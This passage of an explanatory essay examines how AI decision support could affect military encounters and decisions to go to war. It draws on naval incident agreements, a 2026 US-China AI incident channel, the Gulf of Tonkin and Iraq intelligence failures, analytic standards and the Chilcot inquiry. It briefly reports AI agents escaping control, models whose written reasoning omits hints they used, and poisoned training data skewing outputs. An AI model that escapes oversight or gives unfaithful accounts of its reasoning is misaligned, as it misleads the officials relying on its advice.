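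A marking rule helps people judge how serious an encounter is. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a mark may invite interference. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider out of the sea near the Philippines. The American crew operating it radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship left with it. China returned it five days later.

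A telephone call would almost certainly come too late to affect the encounter. If a duty officer needed five minutes to understand the problem and ten more to reach the right person, the boats would have met six minutes before the call. The call could still prevent a second battle by letting one government explain that it had not ordered the first, but only if somebody answered and the caller admitted that the navy had lost control of its boat.

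Drones would have even less time, since two flying towards each other at 300 knots would cover the same six miles in 36 seconds. An underwater vehicle that broadcasts a signal gives away its position, which would defeat the purpose of many such vehicles. The 1972 agreement hardly covered submerged submarines, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993.

The yearly review may be the easiest part to copy. In her brief, Deeks recommends that states be open about how they investigate AI errors in the field, using reviews of civilian casualties as a model. An admiral could show recordings of the encounter and promise to correct the software. In 1973 he would have promised to talk to a captain, and the other navy could have watched how that captain behaved afterwards. It could watch the boats too, but one software change might alter how the whole fleet behaves in situations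 neither navy has seen yet.

### The channel announced in September 2026

China and the United States have started to build something along these lines, despite their record. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts:

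| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* interprets as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

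The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Beijing presented the talks as a path towards global governance with the United Nations at its centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither description makes clear whether a government should use the channel when a military system misreads a foreign ship.

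In November, Bessent said the United States and China were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on 12 November as proposed. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that it was working.

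After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024, because it also covers conventional operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Officials would need such scenarios to decide what the channel is for.

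A separate military agreement could be more useful if two autonomous boats collided. In September the Chinese and US armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cites a November report that the memorandum was still unfinished and that disagreements within the US administration had delayed it.

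Another problem with the AI channel is that a government may not know when an AI company's model has done something dangerous, whereas a captain under the naval agreement knows when his ship has hit another. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British equivalent. China's government has broad power over its technology companies, but it divides their supervision among several agencies. Either government could therefore fail to report an incident because it did not know about it, even if the channel itself worked.

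### What a call cannot correct

Johnson's message about the Liberty was useful because he knew why his aircraft were in the air and Kosygin did not. By contrast, if a president's software wrongly predicts that a rival will attack within two days, the president doesn't know that the prediction is wrong, and the rival doesn't know that he has received it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that corrupted training data could skew such a system's output, and that the error could lead to a dangerous decision because the system is opaque.

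The president could still call and ask whether an attack was coming, but the answer would tell him little. As an invented example, suppose the software has persuaded him that there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack. A peaceful rival would always deny it, and a rival planning one would deny it 95 times out of 100. After hearing a denial, the president should lower his estimate only to about 29 per cent:

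(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.29

An action that an attacker would be reluctant to take is much better evidence. If 80 per cent of peaceful rivals would agree to pull their troops back from the border, but only 10 per cent of those planning an attack would, a withdrawal should reduce the estimated chance that the rival is planning an attack to about 5 per cent. The president could use the call to ask for a withdrawal.

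A more specific question would also help. If the president said that his analysts had seen 60 military trains near the border, the rival could explain that the trains were returning from an exercise, and the analysts could check this. But the president might have to reveal how his intelligence services had counted the trains. He would also need to know which evidence the software had relied on, and if the software uses a learned model, his staff may be unable to tell him.

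The two governments could discuss some of these problems before a crisis. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. A government could also use the new channel to warn of a fault in a widely available model that both countries' analysts might be using. It would have less reason to warn of a fault found only in its rival's software, which it might want to exploit in a war.

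## How has the advice behind past wars been held to account?

If a president believes a wrong forecast, his rival is unlikely to correct him, so the check has to come from inside his own government. Long before AI existed, leaders going to war relied on reports they could not verify. The United States and Britain have investigated some of these reports and written rules for the people who prepare them. These rules have an advantage over weapons rules as models for AI decision support, because they deal with judgements rather than physical acts.

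### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked USS Maddox, an American destroyer gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, Maddox and another destroyer, USS Turner Joy, reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. On 7 August, the House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2 for a resolution supporting "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces. Johnson later relied on the resolution to fight a full-scale war.

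The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used the agency's files to trace the mistake in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001):

1. An American listening post intercepted an order for North Vietnamese boats to prepare for operations, and warned Maddox of a possible attack. Hanyok concluded that the boats were going to salvage vessels damaged on 2 August.
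2. On a dark night in bad weather, crews who expected an attack took radar and sonar signals for boats and torpedoes.
3. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, cabled that many of these contacts looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He later reported that he was certain the original ambush was real.
4. The NSA issued a translation of another intercept, in which the North Vietnamese seemed to report firing at aircraft and losing two ships. A field station's version had "two comrades" instead. Hanyok thought the message described the battle of 2 August, but he could not find the original Vietnamese text.

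That afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened. Two came from this one intercepted message. A third was the opinion of the Pacific commander, Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who considered the message the best evidence so far.

Hanyok found that the NSA's later summaries left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts, including those suggesting no attack had taken place. He thought analysts were covering up an honest mistake rather than acting on White House orders. In 1968 McNamara still told senators that the intelligence came from an "unimpeachable source". The interception may well have been reliable, but the translation and the choice of what to pass on were not.

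### The estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in less than three weeks and judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

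In 2004, the Senate intelligence committee compared the secret estimate with a version the agencies had published days before Congress voted to authorise war:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing weapons programmes | Introduced with "We judge that" | Stated as fact |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Analysts admitted that they had "little specific information" | No such admission |
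| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy | The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were not for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagreed |

Much of the uncertainty had disappeared before the estimate was published. The biological weapons judgement relied heavily on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts could not question. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story. One of the sources that seemed to support him was a man the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb added in 2005 that the president's daily briefings had been even more misleading than the estimate. Their repetition made very few sources look like many independent reports.

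The Senate committee also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in the old ones. Suppose a conclusion depends on four independent judgements, each 80 per cent likely to be right. The chance that all four are right is only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). An AI system that passes results from one model to the next can lose information about uncertainty in the same way if each model receives only the previous one's conclusion.

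### Standards for analysts

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a director of national intelligence and required common standards for analysis. The director's office issued these in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. When they express likelihood, they must use a fixed scale:

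| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The case for a scale goes back to 1951, when an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official responsible for such estimates, had meant odds of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

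The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Another might think an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one defector.

There is little public evidence that the directive has made American intelligence more accurate. In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues point out that the directive assumes people can apply its standards consistently and that better reasoning produces more accurate judgements. In their experiments, individual reviewers often disagreed about how well a report met the standards, though the combined ratings of several reviewers were more reliable.

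Studies of particular methods have had mixed results. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel and colleagues found that analysts trained in a well-known technique for comparing competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues. Correcting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them, cut the error by 61 per cent. An earlier study by Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were generally accurate and a little too cautious. Those forecasts could be checked because the analysts gave numerical probabilities, but the study did not test the American directive.

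### Applying the standards to an AI assessment

An AI system that answers from a set of intelligence reports should cite a particular report for each claim and warn when several reports come from the same person. That would have helped with Curveball. But a language model also draws on its training, and nobody can list the documents behind what it learned there. A government could treat any claim the system cannot link to a document as an assumption that an analyst must check.

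An AI system's explanation is a poor substitute for a source. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models test questions with hints and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a convincing explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer.

Staff should base their confidence in a system's forecasts on its record, not on how certain its wording is. Suppose a model has given 200 events an 80 per cent chance and 120 of them have happened. Staff should tell the leader that such forecasts come true about 60 per cent of the time. They could do this for troop movements or missile tests, but no model has a comparable record on whether to start a war, so its advice on that question may deserve a low confidence rating, however high the probability it gives.

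**Dissent** is the hardest to reproduce. Staff could ask the same model to argue the opposite case, which might reveal a weak assumption, but its errors would still come from the same training. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which objected to the 2002 estimate's judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme, had its own analysts and its own reputation to lose. A real dissent from an AI assessment would need similarly independent people who could examine the original reports. Even they could miss errors, as the bureau did when it made no such objection about chemical and biological weapons.

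### Teams that argue back

Yee-Kuang Heng, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, wants governments to train officials to question AI advice and to protect those who do. In a brief that Erskine published, he recommends building these habits before a crisis. He also proposes role-playing games and short stories in which officials trust a machine too readily, and a separate team to attack the AI-assisted assessment. He suggests that close allies could challenge each other's results.

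Some evidence suggests that training improves judgement. In a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence between 2011 and 2015, less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts about 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Heng admits that AI training might also make analysts complacent or overconfident, a risk consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

The history of outside challenge teams is less encouraging than Heng suggests. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, Team B, review its estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Team B was right that analysts could be too quick to assume Soviet intentions resembled American ones. But most of its members already distrusted détente, and they exaggerated some Soviet capabilities. For example, they expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number the Soviet Union had.

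Before the Iraq war, Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon also challenged the CIA, arguing that Iraq's links to al-Qaeda were stronger than the intelligence agencies accepted. The Pentagon's inspector general later called this work inappropriate, though not illegal. A challenge team can push advice in the direction its sponsors want. With AI, officials could do the same by choosing which model raises the objections. Having a legislature or an independent official choose the challengers would reduce this risk.

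Britain's Ministry of Defence drew lessons from Iraq in *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages staff at every level to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up an office for net assessment and challenge, which uses wargames and outside studies to test assumptions. American intelligence researchers are developing an AI system that criticises analysts' draft reports and suggests evidence they missed. This seems a safer use of AI than asking it for a recommendation, since the analyst has to form a judgement first.

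### What Chilcot could read

Britain's most thorough examination of a decision to go to war was the Iraq Inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot. It began in 2009 and reported in 2016, after studying more than 150,000 government documents and hearing more than 150 witnesses. Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options, and that officials had presented judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

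The documents let the inquiry compare what analysts had written with what ministers told the public. In his foreword to a September 2002 dossier, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The assessments did not support that certainty. The inquiry also found that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had concluded that one of its sources was lying but had not told the prime minister's office.

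The Chilcot inquiry could establish much less where officials had kept no proper record. The government's legal case required Blair to decide that Iraq had committed further breaches of a Security Council resolution. His office confirmed in writing that this was his view, but the inquiry could not determine its precise basis.

AI could improve such records. A system can log every question, the documents it searched and each version of its answer, whereas an informal conversation may leave no record. But a log does not explain why a model gave an answer or why the leader believed it. Erskine and Miller warn that a state may be unable to explain or defend a decision to go to war if opaque software played a large part in it. Investigators would at least want to ask the same model the same questions again. The government would need to preserve a copy for them, because an AI company may withdraw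 a model within two or three years, and the inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion.

### Judging without a full record

Sarah Logan argues that investigators can hold people to account even if they never learn how a model works. She draws three practices from the work of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had to decide what had happened even though they had few reliable documents and were not experts in the technologies involved.

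Corroboration means comparing evidence of different kinds. When the tribunal tried the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić for the massacre at Srebrenica, shell casings and the contents of mass graves supported the survivors' accounts. Contestability means letting opponents attack the evidence. In a later Srebrenica case, defence experts disputed the DNA methods used to identify victims, and the judges decided that the challenge had strengthened their trust in the results. Authentication means establishing where evidence came from and whether anyone has altered it. For AI, this would include establishing the history of the training data.

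This would shift an inquiry's focus from the model's inner workings to the conduct of the people around it. Investigators could ask whether officials had independent support for the model's conclusion, whether anyone had been free to dispute it, and whether officials knew where the data came from. A minister who could answer none of these questions would be responsible for relying on the advice, however opaque the software was.

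Logan also recognises a weakness in the tribunal's approach. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth but refused to discuss how it had obtained them, and the judges accepted them largely because they trusted the source. An AI company could likewise ask investigators to trust a product whose workings are a trade secret. McNamara's "unimpeachable source" shows the risk of accepting such an assurance. If a pre-emptive war had prevented the predicted attack, investigators would also have no physical evidence like the graves at Srebrenica to examine.

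### Who would take responsibility?

When many people in an organisation contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, and with an AI system involved they can blame that too. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes to address this problem with an AI oversight body that would advise those deciding on the use of force. Proxy responsibility means that a person accepts responsibility for the output of a machine, which cannot bear responsibility itself. In a brief for Erskine's project, Sienknecht adds that the body should have links to the armed forces, politics, the law and the economy. Its members would include lawyers, ethicists, developers, integrators, decision makers and people from civil society.

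A later inquiry could question the members of such a body, and they would have a strong reason to reject a system they did not understand. But the body would only advise, so its members might have to answer for a decision that a president made against their advice. Including developers and decision makers would add expertise, but they would then be overseeing their own work.

Erskine is firmer about political leaders, arguing in her own brief that using AI neither shifts nor reduces their responsibility for going to war, and that governments should say so explicitly. The two positions are compatible if the oversight body is responsible for whether the system was fit to use and the leader is responsible for acting on its advice. The rules would have to set out this division in advance, because after a disaster each side would want to change it.

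### Learning too late

Erskine and Jenny Davis use the Chilcot inquiry as an example of institutional learning, in which a state examines what it did and changes how it works. They warn that AI could weaken states' ability to learn this way. New systems may bypass established lines of accountability, and investigators may be unable to examine part of the decision. Cutting the time for checks and relying on models trained on past data would weaken that ability further. If states stop learning, Erskine and Davis expect them to become less responsive to criticism and to international norms against war.

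This argument is theoretical, and it is too early for good evidence. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, expects AI to help armed forces learn faster if they collect the right data and their leaders are willing to change. Both outcomes seem possible. A ministry that scores its system's forecasts every month would probably learn more than one that relies on memory, but its officials would first have to want to know the ministry's errors.

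The main objection to all these remedies is that they tend to work only after a war has begun. Hanyok's study became public in 2005, 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin resolution. Secrecy lengthens the delay. Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box" because the public cannot see what the government is doing and officials cannot see how the model works.

Some checks operate before force is used. In August 2013, before a vote on military action in Syria, the British government published its intelligence chiefs' judgement that the Syrian regime was "highly likely" to have carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that this was not completely certain, and members voted against action by 285 to 272. Many members had other reasons for their vote, but Parliament had a more candid account of the uncertainty than it had before the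 Iraq war in 2003.

Candid advice has little effect if decision-makers do not read it. The 2002 estimate included the dissents on Iraq's nuclear programme before Congress voted, yet the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, maintains that the Bush administration decided on war without relying on intelligence, which it used mainly to win public support. If he is right, a more accurate estimate might not have changed the president's mind, though it would have made the war harder to justify to Congress. A leader could also use an AI assessment mainly to win support for a war, and legislators without access to the model would struggle to challenge the assessment before they voted.
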